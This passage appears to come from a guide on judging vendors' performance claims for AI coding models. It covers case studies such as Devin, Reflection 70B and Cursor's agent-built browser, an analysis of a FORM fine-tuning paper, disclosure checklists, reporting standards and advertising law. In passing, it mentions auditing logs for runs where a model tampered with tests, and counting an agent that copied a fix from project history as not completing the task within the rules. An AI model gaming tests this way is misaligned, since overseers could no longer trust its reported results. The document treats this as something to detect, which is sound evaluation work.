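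According to LeadDev, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, who had used Devin, said that it was very impressive in practice and that the examples weren't just cherry-picked. His account is useful evidence from outside the company that makes Devin, but it doesn't include a success rate.

Wu's announcement reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a random quarter of SWE-bench, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier model working without help. This was a large advance, but Devin still failed about six issues out of seven. A company testing such an agent on ten similar tasks has a 78% chance of seeing at least one success, so it could make an impressive video even if the agent fails most tasks.

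In January 2025, the Answer.AI team published its own results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin failed 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at three, and the other three were inconclusive. Two of the three successes came early, so a reviewer who stopped after them would have had a much better impression. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures don't show what Devin can do now.

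### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, founder of the start-up OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for general use rather than for coding. According to The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer said it could compete with the top closed models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

OthersideAI had trained the model to reflect on its answers and correct them. In a launch screenshot, someone asks which planet is closest to the sun, and the model answers Venus, reflects, and changes its answer to Mercury. The screenshot shows that the model could correct a mistake, but not that it corrected more wrong answers than it changed from right to wrong.

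The announcement also included benchmark scores, and The Decoder reported at launch that OthersideAI had used a tool to check for overlap between the model and the tests. But outside testers couldn't reproduce the scores. IBM recounts that Shumer apologised five days after making the claims, writing "I got ahead of myself". He later acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

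People also disputed the hosted version, which was available to try online. Some of its responses seemed to refer to Claude, so people suspected that Anthropic's model was writing the answers. Sahil Chaudhary of Glaive AI, which supplied the training data and ran the hosted version, replied in a post-mortem. According to VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report*, he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour but denied using Claude or filtering words from the output. He also released files so that others could check the model.

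People who try a model on a vendor's server can't be sure which model is answering. If they can download the weights and run the model themselves, they don't have to take the vendor's word for it.

### The browser that agents built

In January 2026, Cursor published an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents built a web browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reported that the agents had worked for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the post drew over 6 million views.

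The agents ran on OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2, so this wasn't a demonstration of a fine-tuned model. Lin did find that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. But the post doesn't list the tasks or give any counts for this comparison, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the difference was.

Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. The developer reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly and that Cursor had not identified any version that worked. The developer conceded that Cursor's post never explicitly claimed the browser was functional. On Hacker News, nindalf objected to Truell's description of the rendering engine as "from-scratch",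 because the project's listed dependencies included existing software for reading web pages. nindalf called the result just Servo, an existing open-source browser engine, "with extra steps".

Cursor soon added build instructions. Willison (2026) reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign. Willison took the glitches as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

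Lin answered other criticisms in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser to be usable software and that nobody could steer the agents during a run. The agents had picked almost all the dependencies themselves, because Lin's instructions didn't specify which parts they had to write. They had also switched JavaScript off while still working on it. Lin had let them introduce brief build errors because requiring every commit to compile would have slowed all the agents down.

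That explanation weakens the critic's test. At the project's peak of roughly 1,000 commits an hour, the agents made 100 commits in about six minutes. The test proved that the published code was broken, but not that the browser had never worked. Willison's test can't show what the agents had built by launch day, because he used a version that Cursor had updated after the complaints.

The demonstration also lacked a baseline, which the critic embedding-shapes supplied. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days to build a 20,000-line browser that displays web pages. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million lines by then. The comparison is rough because a person guided the smaller project and the two browsers may not have the same features, but it suggests that displaying a few pages didn't require thousands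 of agents.

Cursor later ran a better test, in which readers can tell what it compared and how it measured success. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software" and compared the old system of agents with a new one. Both systems had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation, with the same models and time budget, and Cursor graded them on held-out tests. With the model Grok 4.5, the new system passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old one before its second hour. Cursor chose a task that the old system had already struggled with, so the comparison probably favored the new one.

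### Reading the charts

A launch chart can mislead even if every number on it is correct. Heron scored 50.0% on Alder's tasks and Summit scored 47.5%. If the bars start at zero, Heron's is 5% taller, but if they start at 45%, it is twice as tall. A cut axis is easier to defend when the chart uses points or lines, because readers compare their positions rather than their lengths. An axis that starts at zero can also hide differences that matter.

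It is harder to notice when a launch table leaves out rival models, as Cursor's did for Composer 2. A reader can check for omissions by looking up which models led the same benchmark in the week of the launch.

Comparing models at different effort levels can reverse a result. On CursorBench, Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 when both run at their highest effort and when both run at their defaults. But a chart comparing GPT-5.5 at its highest effort with Opus 4.7 at its default would put GPT-5.5 ahead by 2.7 points.

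In June 2026, some readers objected to a Cursor chart whose cost axis ran backwards, from expensive to cheap, while others found it normal. The design is defensible because many charts put the best results at the top right, and reversing the cost axis moves cheap, high-scoring models there. Readers who skip the labels may mistake the cheapest model for the most expensive, but that would hurt a vendor that competes on price. A clearly labelled reversed axis is therefore a much smaller problem than leaving out a rival or comparing models at different effort levels.

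Copying a chart into a small table with each model's effort setting, score and cost per task keeps the choice of axes from affecting the comparison. Any missing setting also shows up as an empty cell.

### A demonstration that would carry weight

Alder could make a convincing demonstration without much extra work. Before running either model, it would publish a list of twelve tasks, preferably supplied by a few customers. Heron and Summit would each attempt every task once, with the same request and files. Alder would then post all 24 logs unedited, with full prompts and timestamps, and state how many tasks each model solved. It could still make a short, lively video, as long as it linked to the full logs. If the models built something, Alder would also publish the exact version it showed, with instructions for running it.

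Suppose Heron solves eight of the twelve tasks and Summit solves six. Viewers can be 95% confident that Heron's success rate on such tasks is above about 39%, and they can read the four failures to see whether Heron made small slips or misunderstood the request. They still can't conclude that Heron is better than Summit, because a lead of fewer than six tasks can't be statistically significant with one run per task.

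## A complete example: an 8-billion-parameter model against much larger ones

Particle physicists use the programming language FORM to simplify formulas that are far too long to work out by hand. General models have very little knowledge of FORM. In September 2026, Chargeishvili published *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, in which a small model trained on FORM beat models up to 95 times its size. The paper gives enough detail to check the claim step by step.

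### The design

Chargeishvili made FORM-8B by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 4,633 examples. The examples included computations with one right answer, open-ended programs, tutorial code, and questions and answers about the FORM language. The FORM program served as the checker, since it can run code and show whether it works. Training took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. It left the original weights unchanged and adjusted a small set of added weights, about 0.5% of the total.

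The test had four sets of tasks: 664 computations with a fixed output, 100 open-ended requests, 44 tutorial exercises and 32 self-contained problems. Every model attempted each task once, at temperature zero.

The seven baselines were six larger models with downloadable weights and the unmodified Qwen3-8B. The larger models received the first 6,000 characters of a FORM syntax guide with each request, and FORM-8B received no guide. Without the guide, none of the larger models wrote a valid program for any of the 100 open-ended requests.

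These are the results in percent. "Ran" means that FORM executed the program without an error, and "correct" means that the output matched a reference answer. FORM could check the answers to only some of the tasks in the three smaller sets.

| Model | 664 computations, correct | 100 open-ended, ran | 89 open-ended, correct | 41 tutorial, correct | 22 self-contained, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
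| FORM-8B | 97.7 | 83 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.5 | 55 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 50.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8 | 65 | 5.6 | 19.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3 | 48 | 3.4 | 14.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 47.6 | 11 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.6 | 39 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.6 | 8 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (base model, no guide) | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the last column, the scores for Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-120B come from runs without the guide.

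### Programs that run and programs that are right

On the open-ended requests, 83% of FORM-8B's programs ran, but only 18% of the checkable ones were correct. For example, one program that Chargeishvili prints was supposed to add up the first five powers of x. It ran without an error but printed only the fifth power, because each pass through its loop overwrote the sum so far.

Chargeishvili graded correctness by having FORM subtract the model's expression from the reference and check that the result was zero. This avoids one common kind of false rejection because it accepts any equivalent way of writing the answer, such as b times b for b squared.

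It can't help when the request is vague, though. Chargeishvili read the 89 tasks and found many that didn't fully specify the answer. In one, the reference multiplies the result by a symbol that isn't in the request. A program that correctly implements a sensible reading of that request still fails, so the 18% and the rivals' scores are lower bounds.

The ranking on the tutorial exercises also depends on whether we count programs that ran or programs that were correct. GLM-5.3 wrote 24 programs that ran, FORM-8B wrote 19, and GLM-5.2 wrote 14. But nine of GLM-5.2's programs were correct, compared with eight of GLM-5.3's and six of FORM-8B's. A launch page could have named either GLM-5.3 or GLM-5.2 the winner, depending on which count it used.

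Gaps like these are normal for specialised languages. *DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 18 such languages. On average, 31.4% of the programs passed a syntax check and 11.6% did what the task required.

### Whether the leads could be luck

FORM-8B missed about 15 of the 664 computations. Even if GLM-5.2 had solved all of those, FORM-8B would still have solved about 163 that GLM-5.2 missed. A split of 163 to 15 doesn't happen by chance between equally good models.

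On the 89 open-ended tasks, FORM-8B solved 16, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 solved five each. Chargeishvili compared the models task by task with the exact McNemar test and got p = 0.007 against each of them. With a lead of 11 tasks, that p-value is possible only if FORM-8B solved 13 tasks that the other model didn't, and the other model solved two that FORM-8B didn't. The result remains significant after Holm's correction for testing on four benchmarks, which requires the second-smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.017.

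The two smallest sets don't establish a leader, as Chargeishvili says. GLM-5.2 solved three more tutorial exercises than FORM-8B (p = 0.375), and GLM-5.3 solved two more of the self-contained problems (p = 0.727). On sets this small, a lead would have to be at least 15 percentage points on the tutorials and 27 on the self-contained problems to be significant, so the larger models could be much better at such work without these tests showing it.

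### What the training added

FORM-8B's gain over its base model looks enormous, because the base model scored zero on almost everything. But the base model in the table had no guide. Chargeishvili also ran both models with the guide on the 100 open-ended requests, which gives a fairer measure:

| Programs that ran, of 100 | Without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (base model) | 0 | 34 |
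| FORM-8B | 83 | 88 |
| Gain from training | 83 | 54 |

A few pages of text added 34 points without any training, and training added another 54. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning worked, and few vendors publish anything like it. The different prompts don't explain FORM-8B's lead either, since its score rose slightly when it had the same guide as its rivals. The table has no score for the base model with the guide on the 664 computations, so we can't tell how much of the 97.7% a prompt alone would have achieved.

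With the same guide, the 8-billion-parameter base model wrote more working programs (34) than Gemma 4 (11) or the newer and larger Qwen3.8-27B (8). That would be strange if all three had a suitable setup. Temperature zero may have hurt Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, as it hurt a fine-tuned Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, or the software may have extracted their code incorrectly. A reader should want to see some of the failed answers before repeating that FORM-8B beat Qwen3.8-27B by 97 points. These doubts don't affect the comparison with the GLM models.

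Chargeishvili also varied the training data. A version trained only on 2,465 fixed-answer computations scored 96.1% on the 664 computations, almost as high as the full model, but only 29 of its 100 open-ended programs ran. Training on the broader mix fixed this problem. A model trained on a quarter of the mix (1,158 examples) scored 76.2% on an earlier version of the open-ended set, compared with 84.2% for the full mix, which is somewhat encouraging for teams that want to do the same for their own language.

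The paper credits much of the success to checking every example with FORM, but the experiments don't really isolate the effect of checking. Training on an earlier dataset of unchecked code produced a score of 90.1% on that same version of the test, higher than training on the checked data did. The score counts programs that ran, whether or not they were correct, so the unchecked data may well have led the model to write more incorrect programs. The published comparison doesn't show whether it did.

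Another variant did better than the released model on the open-ended requests, with 88 programs that ran. Chargeishvili chose the released model because its training included examples with documentation in the prompt, which suits users who paste in reference material. The 83% is therefore not the highest score picked from several variants.

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the new data doesn't exercise, and the paper also reports tests for this. The score fell from 76.5% to 73.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 92.0% to 90.5% (three problems) on a set of 200 school mathematics problems, and by one problem on HumanEval. None of these tests involves using tools or working through a repository, so they don't show whether FORM-8B could run a whole project.

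In Chargeishvili's demonstration, an agent had to extend an existing physics calculation. Qwen3.8-27B did the general work and passed anything in FORM to FORM-8B. GLM-5.2, working alone with the guide, took more steps, used far more tokens, and had to repair its FORM code several times. This was only one task, and the paper calls it a demonstration, not a controlled study. Still, the most realistic use for such a model is probably as a specialist that handles one language inside a larger system.

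### Where the claim is weak

Chargeishvili calls the larger models "frontier" models, but didn't test the strongest closed models of September 2026, such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, because testing them would have cost money and because their makers change them without notice, so nobody could reproduce the results later. The concern about reproducibility is fair, and Zhou and colleagues left closed models out of DSL-Bench for much the same reasons, but a dated score that nobody can reproduce exactly is still much better than no score. Cost is a weaker reason. At 50 cents an attempt, all 840 tasks would cost $420, and a random 100 of the 664 computations would be enough to reveal a gap of about ten points.

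The models also had to write each program without running it. Physicists and modern coding agents can run a FORM program, read the error message, fix the line and try again. Being unable to test and fix their code probably hurt the general models most, because they were working from a short guide to a language they barely knew, while FORM-8B had already seen thousands of programs. The test is a good measure of what each model knows about FORM, but a poor measure of which one would get a physicist's work done.

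The same people made the benchmarks and the model. This matters most for the open-ended requests, where the reference answers and the training data came from the same family of pipelines. When a request is vague, FORM-8B may guess the missing convention because that convention appeared in its training data. The paper acknowledges this. If four of the 13 tasks that only FORM-8B solved came from such guesses, the split would be 9 to 2, p would rise to 0.07, and the result would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level.

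The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the 664 computations. FORM-8B gets 97.7% of them right but only 14.6% of the tutorial exercises. GLM-5.2 drops much less, from 75.5% to 22.0%. One likely reason is that the computations resemble FORM-8B's training examples more closely than the tutorial exercises do. If so, the 97.7% is a reliable estimate of how the model would do on similar computations, but a poor estimate of how it would do on FORM in general.

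The study also used GLM-5.2 to audit some of the training data and to judge the answers to the 32 self-contained problems, including ten that FORM couldn't check because the model being tested had to invent its own polynomial. There's no sign that GLM-5.2 favoured its own answers. It passed only ten of the 32, although FORM found 11 correct among the 22 it could check. The scores in the table don't depend on the judge. The audit is a smaller matter, but it means FORM-8B's training drew on the judgement of one of the large models it beat.

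Putting all this together, the evidence supports a claim like this:

> With one attempt per task and no chance to run its code, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on FORM wrote correct programs more often than six larger open-weight models that were given a short syntax guide. It was clearly better on 664 fixed-answer computations and probably better on 89 open-ended tasks. The model's author built all of these tasks.

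That is narrower than "an 8B model beats frontier models", but it's still an impressive result for 35 minutes of training.

### The run that would change it most

The most useful additional test would run a leading closed model as an agent, with the whole FORM manual and the FORM program to test its code. FORM-8B should get the same tools and the same number of tries. Both models should receive the error messages and output from their code, but never the reference answer.

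There is already good evidence that closed models can use FORM this way. Camarda, Cieri and colleagues (2026) had Claude models carry out a new calculation of how proton collisions produce W and Z bosons, with FORM as the main tool for the algebra. The work took several hundred sessions over two months, and physicists set the goals and reviewed the results. The final formulas agreed with an independent numerical program to within a few parts in ten thousand, and the checks exposed mistakes in existing software. In *FeynFacet*, Kang, Vogelsang and Zhang (2026) used agents running on GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and other closed models. The agents wrote the same algebra for FORM and two other programs, and the three sets of results matched.

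Neither project counted its failed FORM programs, so neither gives a score that can be compared with 97.7%. Both are still good evidence that closed models can write at least some working FORM programs when they can run FORM.

Feedback can make a large difference even on a tiny task. In one example from *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), which tests models in deliberately strange programming languages, a model had to add two numbers. Its first program failed all six tests. After seeing that program's output and the expected output, the model wrote a second one that passed them all. A FORM user would get less help, since a real interpreter doesn't provide the right answer.

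Documentation isn't always enough, so the closed model might still do badly. In *LQCDMaster* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code had the documentation for PyQUDA, a specialised physics library, but failed to produce a working script for any of 20 tasks of the benchmark's simplest kind. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing specialist system, who had little reason to tune Claude Code's setup, but a score of zero is hard to explain by setup alone.

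*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes a test design that would suit FORM. Each agent works through 80 problems in one language in a single session and can run its code locally. It gets no solved examples and never sees the hidden tests. If an agent works out on the third problem why its loop keeps overwriting a sum, it can use that knowledge on the remaining 77, as a person learning the language would.

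A closed model would most likely catch up with FORM-8B on most of the 664 computations, and perhaps pass it on the tutorial exercises. FORM-8B's remaining advantage would be getting the answer in one cheap attempt on a single machine, which could still matter a great deal to a group that needs thousands of small FORM programs. If the closed model stayed 20 points behind even with the manual and the error messages, Chargeishvili could drop most of the qualifications in the sentence above.

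## What the vendor should disclose

A reader can take the FORM claim apart because Chargeishvili published the base model's scores, the help each model received, the number of attempts and the weak points of the reference answers. Most launch pages have a chart and a footnote. To make its claim just as easy to check, a vendor would have to publish the following:

| Item | Why the claim can't be judged without it | What its absence suggests |
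|---|---|---|
| Base model and version | The vendor's training may have added a lot or almost nothing | A small gain, or a wish to look self-made |
| Rival's exact version, test date and effort | One product name can cover several models and settings | An old score or a low setting |
| Who ran each score | Different testers can get scores several points apart | A mix of measured and quoted scores |
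| Source, number and dates of the tasks | Nobody knows which work the result applies to | A small test, or one that suits the model |
| Harness, prompts and context | The setup may have produced the lead | A better setup for the vendor's model |
| Attempts and runs | The best of 16 attempts looks like a single success | Extra attempts, or one lucky run |
| Grader and its error rate | Wrong grades can create a lead | Nobody read the graded answers |
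| Exclusions and refusals | A few dropped tasks can change the winner | Often nothing, but "none" takes one word |
| All benchmarks tried | One win in ten may be luck | Losses or ties elsewhere |
| Cost per task | A cheap token is no bargain if the model uses many more of them | Heavy token use |
| Overlap checks | The model may have seen the answers | No search, or a weak one |
| Intervals | The margin may be smaller than chance variation | A margin that could be luck |
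| Tasks the model lost | Buyers can't tell whether their work is in a weak area | Losses that would spoil the headline |

The first nine items, except the grader's error rate, are essential because only the vendor knows them and the claim could mean something quite different without them. The grader's error rate is desirable, since buyers can estimate it if they can read the answers. Cost is essential if the announcement mentions price. The last three items are also desirable, because readers can work out a rough confidence interval from the number of tasks, and an overlap search matters less if every task was created after the model's training.

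Vendors can disclose all of this briefly. In the notes to its FrontierCode 2.0 charts, Cognition states in about twenty words that each model ran at its best reasoning effort and that cost means the average spend per run at list prices, including public discounts. Those are two of the hardest details to guess.

An omission is weak evidence of dishonesty, because almost everyone leaves something out. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked whether basic settings, such as the temperature and the prompt template, were reported. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of these settings and the developers' records had none. Some developers may have published the settings in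 documents that the database doesn't cover. The table's last column is therefore a list of things to ask about. A vendor that refuses to tell a buyer the rival model's effort setting gives more cause for doubt than one that forgot to put it on the launch page.

### A disclosure in about 150 words

Suppose Alder trains a new version of Heron and tests it on fresh tasks. It could publish this:

> Alder fine-tuned Heron 2 from Larch-70B v1.3, and training ended in May 2026. We tested the models on 400 tasks from 31 customers' booking systems, all written in June or later. Heron did not train on these customers' code. Heron solved 52.0% of the tasks, Summit 4.1 solved 47.0% and Larch solved 46.0%. Heron's lead over Summit is 5.0 points (95% interval 1.1 to 8.9). We ran every model in September, three times per task, offline, at its highest effort setting, in the open harness Ferry 2.2 with identical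 prompts and documentation. We graded the answers with the customers' hidden tests. Reviewers disputed 4 of 50 grades for Heron and 3 of 50 for Summit. Summit refused nine runs, which we counted as failures. At list prices, an attempt cost $0.60 with Heron and $2.00 with Summit. On database migrations, Summit solved 61% of tasks and Heron solved 44%. Summit also led by six points on SWE-bench Multilingual, the only other benchmark we ran. Prompts, per-task results and 40 sample tasks are online.

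A typical launch sentence for the same model would be "Heron 2 beats the leading frontier models on real-world coding at a fraction of the cost." These are its gaps:

Suppose a vendor claims that Heron 2 beats the leading frontier models on real-world coding at a fraction of the cost. The vendor should disclose how many points Heron 2 won by and whether the lead could be due to chance. It should name the frontier models it tested, with their versions and effort settings. It should also say where the coding tasks came from, how many there were, and who graded them. Finally, it should specify whether the cost is per token, per attempt or per solved task.

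The disclosure shows that parts of the slogan are wrong. Alder tested only one frontier model, and Summit did better on the public benchmark, so "real-world coding" is too broad. The refusals matter little, because they affected nine of 1,200 runs and could change Summit's score by at most 0.75 points. The price claim is true: Heron costs $1.15 per solved task, and Summit costs $4.26.

Alder could have written "Heron 2 beats Summit 4.1 by five points on booking software, at under a third of the cost," which is accurate and about as short as the slogan.

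### Secret tasks, customer code and recipes

Vendors have reasons to keep some things private. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends holding back part of every test set to limit contamination. It adds that a small reserve isn't enough, because developers can use the published tasks to generate similar ones for training. How much to withhold is still an open question.

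A vendor can describe its tasks without publishing them. Alder's disclosure gives the source, number and dates of its tasks, none of which helps anyone train a model. Alder also published 40 of its 400 tasks, and it should replace those 40 before the next test. Someone outside the vendor should choose which tasks to publish, or the vendor should choose them at random, because otherwise it is likely to pick the ones that look best.

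Alder can also prove that it didn't change the tasks after seeing the scores. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one comma gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. Before running any model, Alder would save each task with its tests as a file and publish the hashes of all 400 files. After the results come out, an auditor would draw 40 tasks at random, read them, and check that their hashes are on the list.

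If a tenth of the tasks had unfair tests, the auditor's sample of 40 would have about a 1% chance of missing all of them. If only four of the 400 were unfair, that chance would be about 65%, so this kind of sample catches widespread problems but often misses isolated ones. The hashes also can't show whether Heron trained on the tasks. And if Alder published hashes for five task sets and later mentioned only the one on which Heron won, the hashes would prove very little. Alder should therefore commit to one set and name the models it will run.

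An auditor can learn even more from the logs, as outsiders did with IQuestLab's. A vendor that can't publish its logs can show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then publishes how many runs crashed, and in how many the model looked up a fix or tampered with the tests. The vendor usually pays for the audit, so the auditor should disclose the payment, in line with ISED's advice on conflicts of interest.

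The strongest substitute is a test run by a third party that keeps the tasks private and queries both models over the internet. The vendor then can't train on the tasks beforehand or pick the best of several runs. But the tasks pass through the servers that run the vendor's model, so the tester should replace them before testing the vendor's next model, or run the model on its own machines if the vendor will supply the weights. Independent second measurements are rare. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

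In July 2026, the US standards institute NIST launched a public version of this arrangement, a programme that tests volunteers' models on data their developers haven't seen (NIST, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the first phase accepts only a limited number of models and tasks, so a coding vendor will probably need a private tester for now.

To test Summit on a customer's repository, Alder normally has to send the code to servers that Summit's developer runs or rents, which requires the customer's permission. Alder can ask at the same time which facts it may publish. Many customers could agree to counts, dates, programming languages and scores. If a customer refuses, Alder can use its own engineers' code, as Cursor does, or pay programmers to write similar tasks.

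The trade-secret objection is the weakest, because a vendor can disclose everything on the list without revealing its training recipe. Readers need to know the base model, when training ended and whether the training data included the test repositories, but not how the vendor mixed its data or designed its rewards. A base model's name is also hard to keep secret, as Cursor found within hours of launching Composer 2. If a contract prevents the vendor from naming the base model, the vendor can at least publish that model's score under the label "our base model", so that readers can see how much fine-tuning improved it.

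### Reporting standards

No widely accepted standard covers launch claims about coding models, but several documents contain most of what such a standard would need. The best known is AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a preliminary, voluntary draft, released on 30 January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March. As of early December, NIST's list of updates showed no final version.

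The reporting section of NIST's AI 800-2 draft advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual tasks, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the final version to warn against treating a single run as proof of a reliable ability, and they want evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs. This variation matters because a team can plan around a model's failures only if it fails the same tasks each time.

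In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU, built on NIST's draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should grade every model's answers in the same way. They may give the models different prompts if the aim is to see each at its best, but they should record every change to the prompts, the reason for it and its effect. A vendor that did this would reveal whether it had tuned the prompt twenty times for its own model and once for the rival. The guidance leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though most coding claims are now about agents.

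NIST also has a draft on public documentation of models, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). Its proposed templates require a developer to give enough information to identify the model, but training details and evaluation results are optional. A vendor could therefore follow the basic template without publishing any scores for its model, the base model or a rival.

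Academic proposals are closer to what readers need to judge a coding claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six things that every test of an agent should report: the exact model and its reasoning budget, the harness, the environment, the outcomes, repeated runs with their costs and failures, and the logs. The outcomes would include separate counts of tasks attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed with outside confirmation. If Heron copied a fix from the project history, the task would count as completed, but not within the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets similar minimum requirements for reporting prompts, tools and resource limits, but for tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

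Both vendors' reports and the benchmarks themselves need checking. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) provides a checklist for a benchmark's tasks, grading and reporting. Applying it to ten widely used benchmarks exposed faults that could distort an agent's estimated performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

All of these documents are voluntary. Reuel and colleagues come closest to applying one to coding claims, with a system that covers benchmarks such as SWE-bench. The system flags information missing from published results, but it doesn't determine whether a vendor's claim is true.

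### Advertising law

Vendors must follow advertising law. In the US, a 1984 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as the phrase "tests show" or a launch chart of benchmark scores does, the company needs at least that much proof.

The rule covers measurable claims, such as "2.5 points ahead of Summit", but not ordinary boasting, such as "the coding partner of your dreams". A vendor can therefore reduce its legal risk by being vague, even though readers need specific claims.

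The most relevant FTC case concerns another fine-tuned model. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, although Workado's users were submitting marketing material. On non-academic text, it was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance.

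Workado settled with the FTC. Under the final order, it may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The draft order the FTC released for comment also required Workado to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which would be a useful rule for launch pages.

A coding vendor could make Workado's mistake by testing a model on one kind of software and advertising it for all programming. But the FTC's order binds only Workado and covers only products that detect AI-generated content, and none of the agency's well-known AI cases is about a coding model's score. There is also no settled standard for the evidence needed to support AI performance claims. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that evidence to include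 information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Under a 2006 EU directive, an advertisement that names a competitor must not mislead, must compare products that meet the same need, and must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". In a case about supermarket prices that year, the EU's Court of Justice held that if an advertisement leaves out the details of the comparison, the advertiser must tell people where and how they can check them. People without the skill to check may have someone else do it. A claimed win on a secret benchmark could fail the requirement to be verifiable, though giving an independent auditor access might satisfy it.

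UK regulations from 2008 contain much the same conditions. The British advertising code also requires companies to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. No well-known case applies the EU or UK rules to a claim about a coding model. Until a regulator or court takes up such a case, the rules mainly give buyers grounds to ask a vendor for its evidence.

### Contracts that limit outside checks

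Even if a vendor discloses everything on the list, a contract may stop outsiders from publishing their own results. Oracle's database licences have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Programmers call this restriction a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. Amazon's cloud terms have been fairer. They let customers publish benchmark results if they include everything needed to repeat the test, and Amazon may then test the customers' products and publish those results.

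Anyone planning to publish a comparison should check whether the terms of either model, or of any service that hosts them, forbid publishing test results. A company that finds such a clause can usually still run a private trial and act on the result. If a vendor advertises its own wins but forbids customers from publishing their tests, readers should give the wins less weight, because they would be unlikely to hear about the losses.

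Other terms restrict what customers can do with a model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, don't let customers use them to build competing models. Grading Summit's patches and publishing the score is different from training on them, but a company that makes a rival model has to keep the two separate. If Alder saved Summit's successful runs and trained the next Heron on them, it would contaminate its own test and probably break terms like these.

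Publishing Summit's complete logs could let other companies train on them too, so Alder may have to show them only to an auditor. An independent tester that doesn't build models has less reason to worry about terms restricting competing models, but it must still respect any ban on publishing results.

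## Testing the claim on your own code

Even a vendor that discloses everything can't say how well its model will do on somebody else's code. A company with a few months of closed tickets can find out by having both models redo work its engineers have already finished. With 150 tickets, this takes roughly 60 hours of reviewing, plus the time to set up the repositories.

### Preparing the trial

Before running the test, the buyer writes down what result would change its decision. It should require Heron to win by a minimum margin, because one model will nearly always come out slightly ahead, and it should base that margin on the costs of switching. If switching costs $12,000 and agents handle 4,000 tickets a year, the new model has to save $3 per ticket to pay for the switch within a year.

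The buyer then lists every ticket that its engineers opened and closed after both models' training ended. It removes any that no coding agent could do, such as replacing a server, and picks the test tasks at random from the rest instead of letting engineers nominate them. The models should get the original request word for word.

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi et al., 2026) describes a test built at Meta from developers' real sessions with a coding assistant. Most tasks were in Hack, a language Meta developed, and refactoring and new features outnumbered bug fixes, so a benchmark of Python bug fixes would have been a poor guide to that work. Five frontier models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

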